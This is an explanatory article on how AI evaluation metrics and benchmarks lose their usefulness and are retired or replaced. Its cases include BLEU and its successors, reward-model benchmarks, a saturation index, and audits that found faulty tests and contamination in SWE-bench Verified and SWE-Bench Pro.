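# How AI Research Retires and Replaces Its Metrics and Benchmarks

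## What evaluation instruments are and what retiring one means

Evaluation instruments are the tools researchers use to score artificial intelligence systems. Some are formulas that grade a piece of output, such as a translation. Others are sets of questions with an answer key, or complete testing protocols that also specify how to present each question and grade each reply. The scores influence which papers count as advances, which models a company advertises, and sometimes whether it releases a model.

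These tools stay in use for very different lengths of time. BLEU, a formula for scoring machine translation, dates from 2002 and still appears in research papers. Researchers tend to replace tests of reward models, the systems that supply the training signal for many chatbots, with harder ones within about a year.

Standard tests of this kind are older than modern AI. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that buyers in the 1960s compared computers' performance on standard tasks before choosing one. In the 1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency, promoted a similar approach in speech recognition and machine translation. Under their Common Task Framework, competing teams worked from the same public training data and a referee scored every entry. Researchers who had been getting new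 results about twice a year could now check an experiment every hour.

### Metric, test items, leaderboard

A *metric* is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, is a metric, and so is BLEU. A metric includes no test items, so researchers can apply it to many datasets. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items together with a metric and rules for running it. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, scored by accuracy.

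Raji and colleagues' definition of a benchmark also requires that a community of researchers has adopted it as a shared way to compare methods. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) keep this condition. A dataset and scoring script posted online therefore become a benchmark only when researchers agree to use them to compare methods.

In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks. The network, which includes evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, notes that others often call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

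An instrument in use has three layers: the metric, the test items, and the leaderboard or reporting habit around them. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. A reporting habit is less formal, such as including the table of results that reviewers expect in a paper or listing scores in a company's launch announcement.

In machine translation, each layer can easily change without the others. BLEU counts how many words and short phrases a system's output shares with a human translation of the same text. The organisers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, publish new texts every year, and researchers have used BLEU to score translations of successive years' texts, so the items changed while the metric stayed the same. A researcher who has kept a system's translations of an old test set can also score them again with a newer metric, without changing the texts. Reviewers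 who once accepted a BLEU score alone may start asking for a second metric as well, which changes only the habit. An outdated metric therefore needs a different remedy from an outdated test set.

*Contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is a fault of the items. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorise every answer, but they will do better than those who did not see the material. A milder form is tuning a model to a known style of testing, which *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) distinguishes from training on the test itself. A formula such as BLEU cannot be contaminated, though the texts and reference translations used with it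 can.

The reporting layer is the easiest to overlook because it can change while the data and code stay the same. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding ability, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the 2025 launch announcements they examined for it presented it that way. Others presented it as a test of "reasoning" or of software agents' skills, so the same kind of score was used to support different claims.

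Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, changed two layers of one evaluation instrument within a year, first the benchmarks and then the scoring. The instrument, its Open LLM Leaderboard, had ranked freely downloadable language models since 2023. By mid-2024 its benchmarks were saturated, meaning that the best models scored near the ceiling and could not be reliably told apart. The company kept the leaderboard and replaced the benchmarks, as it explained in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. In February 2025 it corrected the scoring. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the software reading answers to one set of mathematics problems had been rejecting correct answers because of their formatting. When Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions, with the questions and models unchanged, the average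 on that set rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

### What a reward model is

Many qualities people want in a chatbot's answer, such as helpfulness or tact, can't be checked against an answer key, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer.

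The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The marks may come from people, from another language model or from an automatic check. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual way of turning such pairs into scores, which goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

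P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Answers with equal scores have an equal chance of being chosen, while a higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance with a one-point lead and about 88% with a two-point lead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices recorded in the data as probable as possible.

Developers then use the scores in two main ways. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, the language model being trained, called the *policy model*, answers a large set of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy model from drifting too far from its starting point.

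*Best-of-N sampling* involves no further training. The policy model writes several answers to the same prompt (Malik and colleagues used 16), the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The difference between best-of-N and RLHF matters when the reward model has a flaw. If it overrates long answers, for example, best-of-N will pick a long answer from the batch without changing the policy model, whereas RLHF will teach the policy model to write at length.

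A reward model is a grader, so a benchmark for reward models tests graders. A typical item contains a prompt, one good answer and at least one bad one. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the good answer highest.

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, appeared in 2024, and the changes that followed separate the same layers as the translation example. For its successor, Malik and colleagues kept accuracy as the metric in five of six subject areas and replaced the items. About 70% of the new prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, whereas RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests. They also paired each right answer with three wrong ones instead of one, so a reward model that guesses at random now scores 25% instead of 50%.

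The sixth area, called Ties, uses a different metric. A request such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, so picking a single winner would make no sense. The scoring rule instead checks whether every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The second check is there because a good grader should separate right answers from wrong ones more strongly than it separates red from green.

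Other teams kept the old prompts and built new tests from them. RM-Bench varies the style and length of the answers, ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench covers additional languages.

How people use the ranking can also change. Malik and colleagues found that high scores on their benchmark correlated with good results in best-of-N sampling, but that a top-scoring reward model could perform poorly in RLHF if it was built on a different base model than the policy model. They therefore advise developers planning to use RLHF not to simply pick the top-ranked model. This advice limits one use of the benchmark without changing its items or metric.

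### Deprecation, full and partial

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) define *deprecation* as avoiding a benchmark when evaluating current and future models. The word has much the same sense in programming, where deprecating a feature means announcing that people should stop relying on it, often well before anyone removes it. In practice, deprecating a benchmark takes a public statement, which the researchers compare to the retraction of a journal article. They say the statement should give the reasons, a timetable, an alternative if one exists, and guidance on how to read old results. The benchmark itself should stay accessible for research and for the record.

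*Partial deprecation* withdraws or repairs some of a benchmark's items or uses while the rest stays valid. SWE-bench, released in 2023, was repaired in this way. It gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model must change the code so that a set of hidden checks passes. Some of the checks rejected correct solutions, and some of the problem descriptions were too vague to solve. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

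San Joaquin and colleagues use this case to write a sample notice, with the real flaws but an invented timetable. In it, they state that scores on the original SWE-bench are no longer valid for comparison. On this view, cleaning up the items made the new scores incomparable with the old ones, even though the task and the scoring method were unchanged.

A benchmark's makers know it best, but they can run out of money or move on to other work. San Joaquin and colleagues would also let government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups issue such a notice, provided that the makers can appeal and can offer to repair the benchmark instead of withdrawing it completely.

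### Four ways out of use

An evaluation instrument can fall out of use because its owner withdraws it, a major user stops reporting it, or a successor replaces it. It can also fade from use without notice.

The tidiest way to retire an evaluation instrument is for its owner to withdraw it. Hugging Face now lists the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored more than 11,000 models, among the archived projects on its *OpenEvals* page. A post by the Hugging Face user burtenshaw on March 14, 2025 called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead". The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced on its *Leaderboards* page that it would archive its rankings at the end of April 2025, keeping past results on display but refusing new entries. Closing a leaderboard does not retire the test items it used. The Open LLM Leaderboard's last set of benchmarks included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU-Pro,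 a tougher version of MMLU. When Baack and colleagues ranked the benchmarks that developers featured in their 2025 launches, a subset of GPQA came second and MMLU-Pro fourth.

A major user cannot close a benchmark, but it can stop reporting scores on it and urge others to do the same. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, citing faulty checks and contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI was a part owner of SWE-bench Verified, having compiled the set, so it was more clearly an outsider when it later judged SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released. After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. Withdrawing a recommendation is a weaker step than ceasing to report scores, and beyond that the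 announcement only advised developers to examine results carefully.

A newer test can displace an older one without anyone rejecting the older one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs a public dashboard of AI progress. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS explained that leading models were nearing the ceiling of earlier benchmarks and that the dashboard would now track SWE-Bench Pro, which is harder. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while the older test has 500, all in Python. Often a successor only partly displaces its predecessor. In the ranking by Baack and colleagues, the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 included both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, as well as the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest that developers use as a test.

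Fading is the hardest to observe, because nobody announces it. The best available hint comes from the same survey, which covered 139 model releases by 11 developers. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues recorded, 38.5% appeared in only one release and 63.2% were used by only one developer. Many of these may have fallen out of use soon afterwards. But the survey spans only one year, and more than a quarter of the benchmarks were new in 2025, so a single appearance could just as easily be the start of a test's use as the end. The documentation template proposed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would make such cases easier to interpret, because a test's makers would state in advance how they plan to update or retire it and which events, such as saturation and contamination, should prompt them to reconsider it.

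## How a benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark is informative as long as differences in scores reflect differences in ability. It may stop being informative because the best models all score about the same, so chance decides their order. Models may also have seen the answers during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Some items may be faulty, so that correct answers fail and incomplete ones pass. These problems often overlap, and a leaderboard alone rarely shows which ones are present.

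### Saturation and stagnation

Some researchers have called a benchmark "saturated" when models matched human performance, and others when scores stopped rising. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term only if the best models score near the maximum and are statistically indistinguishable from each other. Their definition leaves out human performance because two models can both outscore people and still differ measurably from each other.

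Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *stagnated* when its scores can't separate the best models but are still well below the ceiling. A saturated test needs harder items because few of its existing ones remain unsolved. A stagnated test still has many unsolved items, so a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or uses tools, may spread the scores out again. But stagnation can also come from noisy scoring, or from broken items that no honest solution can pass.

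One *saturation index* measures how saturated a benchmark is on a scale from 0 to 1, using only the scores of the five best models and the number of test items.

The calculation starts from the fact that any score is an estimate. Another set of questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different one. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a standard error, which shrinks as the number of items n grows. Akhtar and colleagues use the usual formula for a score s, except that they replace n with a smaller "effective" number, the square root of n:

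SE(s) = √[ s(1 − s) / n_eff ], where n_eff = n^0.5

They then combine the errors of the best model, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

SE_gap = √[ s₁(1 − s₁) / n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅) / n_eff ]

Dividing the gap between the two models by this error gives R, the size of the gap in units of noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

The last step turns R into the index:

S = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie exactly, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 at a gap of one standard error and to 0.02 at a gap of two. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when the index is 0.9 or more, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, and "very low" below that.

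Suppose the best model scores 0.90 on a test of 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 0.88. The effective number of items is about 32, which gives a combined error of 0.079. The gap of 0.02 is about a quarter of the combined error, so the index is 0.94, which is very high. If the formula used all 1,000 items instead, the index would be 0.13, which is low.

| Effective number of items | Combined standard error | R | Index | Label |
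|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 0.442 | 0.05 | 1.00 | very high |
| 32 (the default) | 0.079 | 0.25 | 0.94 | very high |
| 1,000 (full test size) | 0.014 | 1.43 | 0.13 | low |

The index uses the square root of the test size because the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With full test sizes, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would almost never look saturated. The square root reduces this problem, but it makes the index treat a 1,000-item test as if it had 32 items. The index can also label a benchmark "low saturation" when a standard statistical test could not separate its first and fifth models. In the example, even with all 1,000 items counted, the gap is 1.43 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that researchers usually require before they call a difference real.

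Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter by recalculating the index for all their benchmarks. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, with a correlation to the default ranking of 0.92 when they used full test sizes and 0.88 when they ignored test size. The labels were much less stable. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept the same label under full test sizes, and 23.3% when test size was ignored. Replacing the fifth-best model with the third-best left 48.3% unchanged. Most benchmarks that changed label moved to a neighbouring one, but some would move further. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems. Its index is 0.92 by default but would be about 0.14 with the full test size. The index therefore works reasonably well for comparing benchmarks with one another but poorly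 for deciding whether a particular benchmark has passed a saturation threshold.

The saturation index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Its formula contains no ceiling, and Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far instead, so the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench, which regularly adds new questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, although its leading models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but LiveBench is still in their "very high saturation" group.

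### What 60 benchmarks show about age, size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, ranging in age from one month to nine and a half years. They took most of them from reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60, and very high for 14 of those. Using full test sizes in the formula could lower these counts but not raise them, because a larger effective sample can only lower the index.

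Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share with high saturation was 42.9% among those released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the average saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend alone was not statistically significant, but age and test size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included many benchmark properties. A plausible explanation is that developers keep tuning their models against a fixed test, although comparing different benchmarks at one moment cannot prove this. The study may also understate the effect of age, because it only included benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboard data and so missed those that saturated and disappeared years ago. The figure for young benchmarks is arguably more useful to anyone designing a test, because many were already highly saturated within two years of release.

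Larger tests had lower saturation, but some of this result is built into the formula. With the earlier scores of 0.90 and 0.88, raising the number of items from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the default index from 0.94 to 0.52 without any change in the models. Larger tests still have a real advantage because they can detect smaller differences, but adding items that every leading model can solve will not spread the scores.

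The most surprising result is that private benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions secret, had similar saturation to public ones. Akhtar and colleagues advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But the study included only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about one time in sixteen, so even finding no saturation in the private benchmarks would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. The study's failure to detect a benefit therefore doesn't show that there is none. Secrecy is mainly a defence against contamination, and models can saturate a secret test without contamination by becoming good at the task.

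Several other expected safeguards made little difference. Tests that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than others of a similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answer keys or contamination, were more saturated than the 20 without. They were also older, and people have had more time to find faults in older tests, so the study can't show whether the faults caused the saturation.

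### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

The history of SWE-bench shows how a benchmark's scores can rise while faults and contamination go unnoticed. The benchmark asks a model to fix problems in real open-source software and checks each fix with two kinds of hidden tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix, to check that it has not broken anything else. The model earns credit only if every test passes.

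This design takes little work, because the questions and the answer key both come from the projects' own history. But the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail them. The projects are also public and popular, so models are likely to have been trained on the solutions.

OpenAI screened SWE-bench tasks in 2024 to remove faulty ones, including some whose tests failed for reasons unrelated to the model's work, such as the Python version on the testing machine. Developers then routinely reported scores on the resulting 500-task set, SWE-bench Verified, when they announced new models.

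By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

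The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the original fix that the problem description did not mention. For example, the tests for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, tried to load a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a model that solved the problem but named the function differently would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what was described. One of these came from a fix for three separate problems in SymPy, a mathematics library, and its tests covered all three although the description covered only one.

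The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks a model had struggled with, so it overstates the fault rate of the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best model had already scored 80.9%, so the test may have had about three points of room left instead of 19.

### How contamination and faulty tests reinforce each other

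OpenAI first noticed contamination in one of its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description never asked for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the software in question, might have added the parameter around version 4.1, information that came from its training and not from the task.

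To see how common this was, the company used another of its models, GPT-5, to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns per task to elicit details from the other model. A further model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks from memory. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact fix, including line numbers, when given little more than the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment verbatim from the original code.

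These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores, because a model that can recite a fix may also be able to work it out. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. The advantage should be greatest on faulty tasks. If a test requires a function name that the description leaves out, skill alone is little help, but a model that remembers the original fix can supply the name. As models improve and solve most of the sound tasks, memory of the faulty ones can account for a growing share of the remaining difference between their scores.

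These findings led the company to switch from Verified to SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. The new test had longer tasks and seemed less contaminated. The same questioning method found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### SWE-Bench Pro and a second audit

SWE-Bench Pro still took its tasks from the history of software projects, so it had the same risks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it in a similar way.

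An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI reviewed these tasks twice. In one review, software agents that could read and run the code examined each task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged every task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the second found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, which lies between the two counts, led it to withdraw its recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher.

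Some of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements. Others were descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour and tests that checked too little to catch an incomplete fix. The engineers named too little checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Unlike overly strict tests, which lower scores, tests that check too little raise them. The best score, 80.3%, suggests that this effect was large. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks.

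This makes the rise on SWE-Bench Pro hard to interpret. Models almost certainly became better at programming in those eight months, since a gain of 57 points is larger than the entire share of broken tasks. But differences of a few points between leading models could easily come from how each one handled the faulty tasks.

Other developers did not immediately follow OpenAI's lead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with two new models on June 9, still listed both tests more than three months after OpenAI had urged developers to stop using Verified. Claude Mythos 5, the stronger of the two models, scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. The card described the Verified tasks as confirmed by engineers to be solvable, though the February audit had disputed this for 82 of them. Its comparison table had no Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so readers could no longer compare the two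 companies' models on that test.

Claude Mythos 5's score of 95.5% is also above the fair ceiling of about 84%. The model failed about 23 of the 500 tasks, so even if all of those were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed at least about 60 faulty ones. It may have guessed the unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code, or it may have remembered the original fixes. Anthropic screens for memorisation and refers readers to an earlier system card for the method, but the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

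In the same document, Anthropic called GPQA Diamond saturated and planned to stop reporting it. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 94.1% on its 198 science questions, slightly lower than its score on Verified, which Anthropic kept reporting.

There is less evidence of what developers did after the July withdrawal, because Anthropic's card predates it. When the software company Cognition published a new coding test in October, it presented the results alongside those from DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and an earlier version of its own test, none of which belongs to the SWE-bench family. When one index of AI progress dropped SWE-Bench Pro, the index's ranking of models changed, a problem covered in the later discussion of linking scores.

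Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, draws a more general lesson from the 18 months that Verified lasted and proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would contain audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would have been especially helpful for Verified. If every developer had reported one score on all 500 tasks and another without the 82 faulty ones, readers could have seen how much of each model's lead came from the faults.

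Some faults are easy to detect before anyone publishes a score. ProgramBench asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, and hidden tests compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. Before using the benchmark, Anthropic ran the tests on the original programs. In 34 of 200 tasks, the original scored below 90%, so Anthropic excluded those tasks. SWE-bench's faults are harder to catch this way, because the original fix passes its own tests. Someone has to check whether a different correct fix would also pass and whether a wrong one would fail.

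### When saturation is good news

When every leading model does well on a test, the models may simply have mastered it. Akhtar and colleagues therefore regard saturation as neutral in itself and a problem only if scores cluster while real differences or weaknesses remain. Mastery is a more likely explanation when the test items are sound and the models have not seen them before.

The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad comes close to meeting both. This school competition has six problems that require full written proofs. It took place on March 21 and 22, after Anthropic had collected almost all of the training data for Claude Mythos 5, and the company was confident there was no contamination. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 96.7%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% at most settings. Three AI models graded each proof, and the lowest score counted. Of 240 attempts, only one received less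 than full marks from more than one grader.

The competition is now almost useless for ranking Anthropic's strongest models, but the result is still informative because it shows that they can reliably write proofs at this level. Six problems are a narrow sample of mathematics, so the result is only weak evidence of their ability outside similar contests. Saturation is also good news only when the skill is a welcome one. When models saturate a test of dangerous abilities, the test can no longer help show that they are safe, as a later section discusses.

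### Harder items or stricter scoring

Researchers usually respond to a test that is no longer informative by writing harder items. Cognition did this with FrontierCode, its test of whether a model's code is good enough for a project to accept. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on more projects than the previous version, grades answers more strictly, and has reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. The gap between the best and worst scores grew from about 8 points to about 22. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost around 10 points each, while the other four lost between 19 and 26, a difference in ability that the older version had mostly hidden.

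*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, keeps the questions easy and changes the scoring. People can answer the questions without special knowledge, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original question and three close variants that require the same skill, with changes to names, order or layout.

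The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so by the usual measure the test was nearly saturated when it appeared. Kelly and colleagues therefore also measured how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly on all four attempts at each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The stricter score works as follows. A model answers each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

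C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Six correct answers give a value of 1, five give 1/3, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. The score for a group is the product of its four values. A model that makes one mistake in the 24 answers for a group has an ordinary accuracy of 96% there, but its strict score for the group is only 1/3.

Part of the drop from the high 90s to 86% is therefore arithmetic, because requiring a long run of successes lowers a score. The stricter score makes the test more useful if it separates models better, and here it does so modestly. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Carbon, fifth in the ranking, by 2.2 points, with margins of error of 1.5 and 1.7 points, just large enough to leave the lead in doubt. Under strict scoring, the lead was 11.9 points, with margins of 4.3 and 6.4, and is unlikely to be due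 to chance. The models in second to fifth place were still too close to separate. The effect was larger further down the ranking, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 under strict scoring.

Under strict scoring, a failure also rarely means that a model lacks the skill altogether, because each model answered at least one question correctly in nearly every group. On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the lost score came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More time for reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. Developers can act on these findings, which a single-try score of 97% does not show.

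With this method, one faulty question can spoil a whole group. Kelly and colleagues confirmed that people could solve the original questions in 251 groups, then discarded 115 of those groups because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or other problems. Even so, models from different companies often failed the same question in a group. In one case, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though models rarely failed the other three questions. The researchers had checked that group by hand and judged it sound, so the variant may just be harder, but a fault they missed would produce the same pattern.

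Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, which makes the set much harder for models than a random sample of simple requests, so the 86% figure does not measure everyday reliability. It also does not show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try without tools, fewer than the best models did, and no one asked them to repeat the questions or attempt the variants.

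## Why the translation metric BLEU has stayed in use

BLEU can't become outdated the way SWE-bench did, because researchers can apply it to new texts every year. Scores are also still well below the maximum of 1. In an early test, even a human translator's work scored only 0.35. Critics object that BLEU compares the wording of translations instead of their meaning, and that newer metrics match human judgments more closely. Researchers have published such criticism since at least 2006, yet most translation papers still report BLEU.

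### How BLEU scores a translation

Human judges could take weeks or months to evaluate a translation system, while its developers changed it daily and needed to know which changes helped. *BLEU* (2002), by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, proposed a quick automatic substitute, which Papineni and colleagues had first described in an IBM research report in September 2001. The metric stands in for human judges, hence its full name, "bilingual evaluation understudy".

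BLEU compares a system's translation with one or more human translations, called *references*. It first calculates the share of the system's words that also occur in a reference. Repeating a word could easily inflate this share. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", every word of "the the the the the the the" occurs in it. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, so that a word can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice in the reference, so the score is 2/7 instead of 7/7.

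The software then does the same for phrases of two, three and four words. For phrases of n words, the clipped precision is

pₙ = clipped matches of n-word phrases / all n-word phrases in the system's translation

Single-word matches mainly show whether the translation has the right content, and longer matches show whether it reads fluently. Because long phrases match much less often than single words, an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words. BLEU instead uses the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four precisions.

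A system could still score well by translating only the easy parts, so BLEU also has a *brevity penalty*, BP. If the system's translation has c words and the reference has r words, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Suppose the reference translation is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday evening", and a system writes "passed" instead of "approved". The system's sentence matches the reference on eight of nine words, six of eight two-word phrases, four of seven three-word phrases and three of six four-word phrases. The product of these four fractions is 0.19, and its fourth root is 0.66. This is the BLEU score, since the two sentences are equally long and there is no penalty for brevity.

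| System's translation | Meaning | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee passed the new budget on Monday evening | correct | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| The committee rejected the new budget on Monday evening | wrong | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| The committee approved the new budget | incomplete | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
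| On Monday evening the committee passed the new budget | correct | 8/9 | 5/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

A synonym and a serious mistranslation get the same score, because BLEU only registers that one word differs. The last sentence is a good translation, but it shares no four-word phrase with the reference, so the product is zero. In practice, the software adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, so one such sentence lowers the score without reducing it to zero. Papers usually multiply the result by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

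Papineni and colleagues noted that BLEU heavily penalises "East Asian economy" if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". They argued that BLEU only needs to match human judgement on average over many sentences. If the references come from several translators with different styles, the unfair penalties should affect all systems about equally and cancel out in a comparison.

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" reports a test of the metric on 500 sentences from news stories, translated by three commercial systems and two people. With two references, the scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 and ranked the translations in the same order as human judges did, even for two systems that were only 0.01 apart. The better human translator's score rose from 0.26 to 0.35 when four references were used instead of two, so BLEU scores are comparable only when the references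 are the same.

### Matching characters and learning from human ratings

Maja Popović published *chrF* in 2015. It works much like BLEU but compares short sequences of characters, usually up to six, instead of words. BLEU treats "approve" and "approved" as different words, while chrF counts the letters they share. chrF also doesn't depend on how software splits a text into words.

chrF combines precision, P, with recall, R, which is the share of the reference's character sequences that appear in the system's translation. The usual version gives recall more weight:

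chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

BLEU leaves out recall because recall works badly when a sentence has several reference translations. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" contains all of their words but is a bad translation. Test sets now usually have only one reference, so this objection matters less. chrF still gives a low score to a synonym with a different spelling.

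*COMET*, introduced in 2020, is a *learned metric*, meaning a metric that is a trained model. It predicts the score a person would give a translation, based on the source text, the system's translation and a reference translation. Its developers start with a language model trained on text in many languages, then train it further on past machine translations and the scores people gave them. Another version works without the reference.

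Researchers test a metric by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same systems. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. Kocmi (2022) reports in *MT Evaluation* that BLEU's correlations at the annual WMT competition ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 between 2015 and 2020. chrF had higher correlations in every year except 2020, and it was also higher that year when Chinese was excluded.

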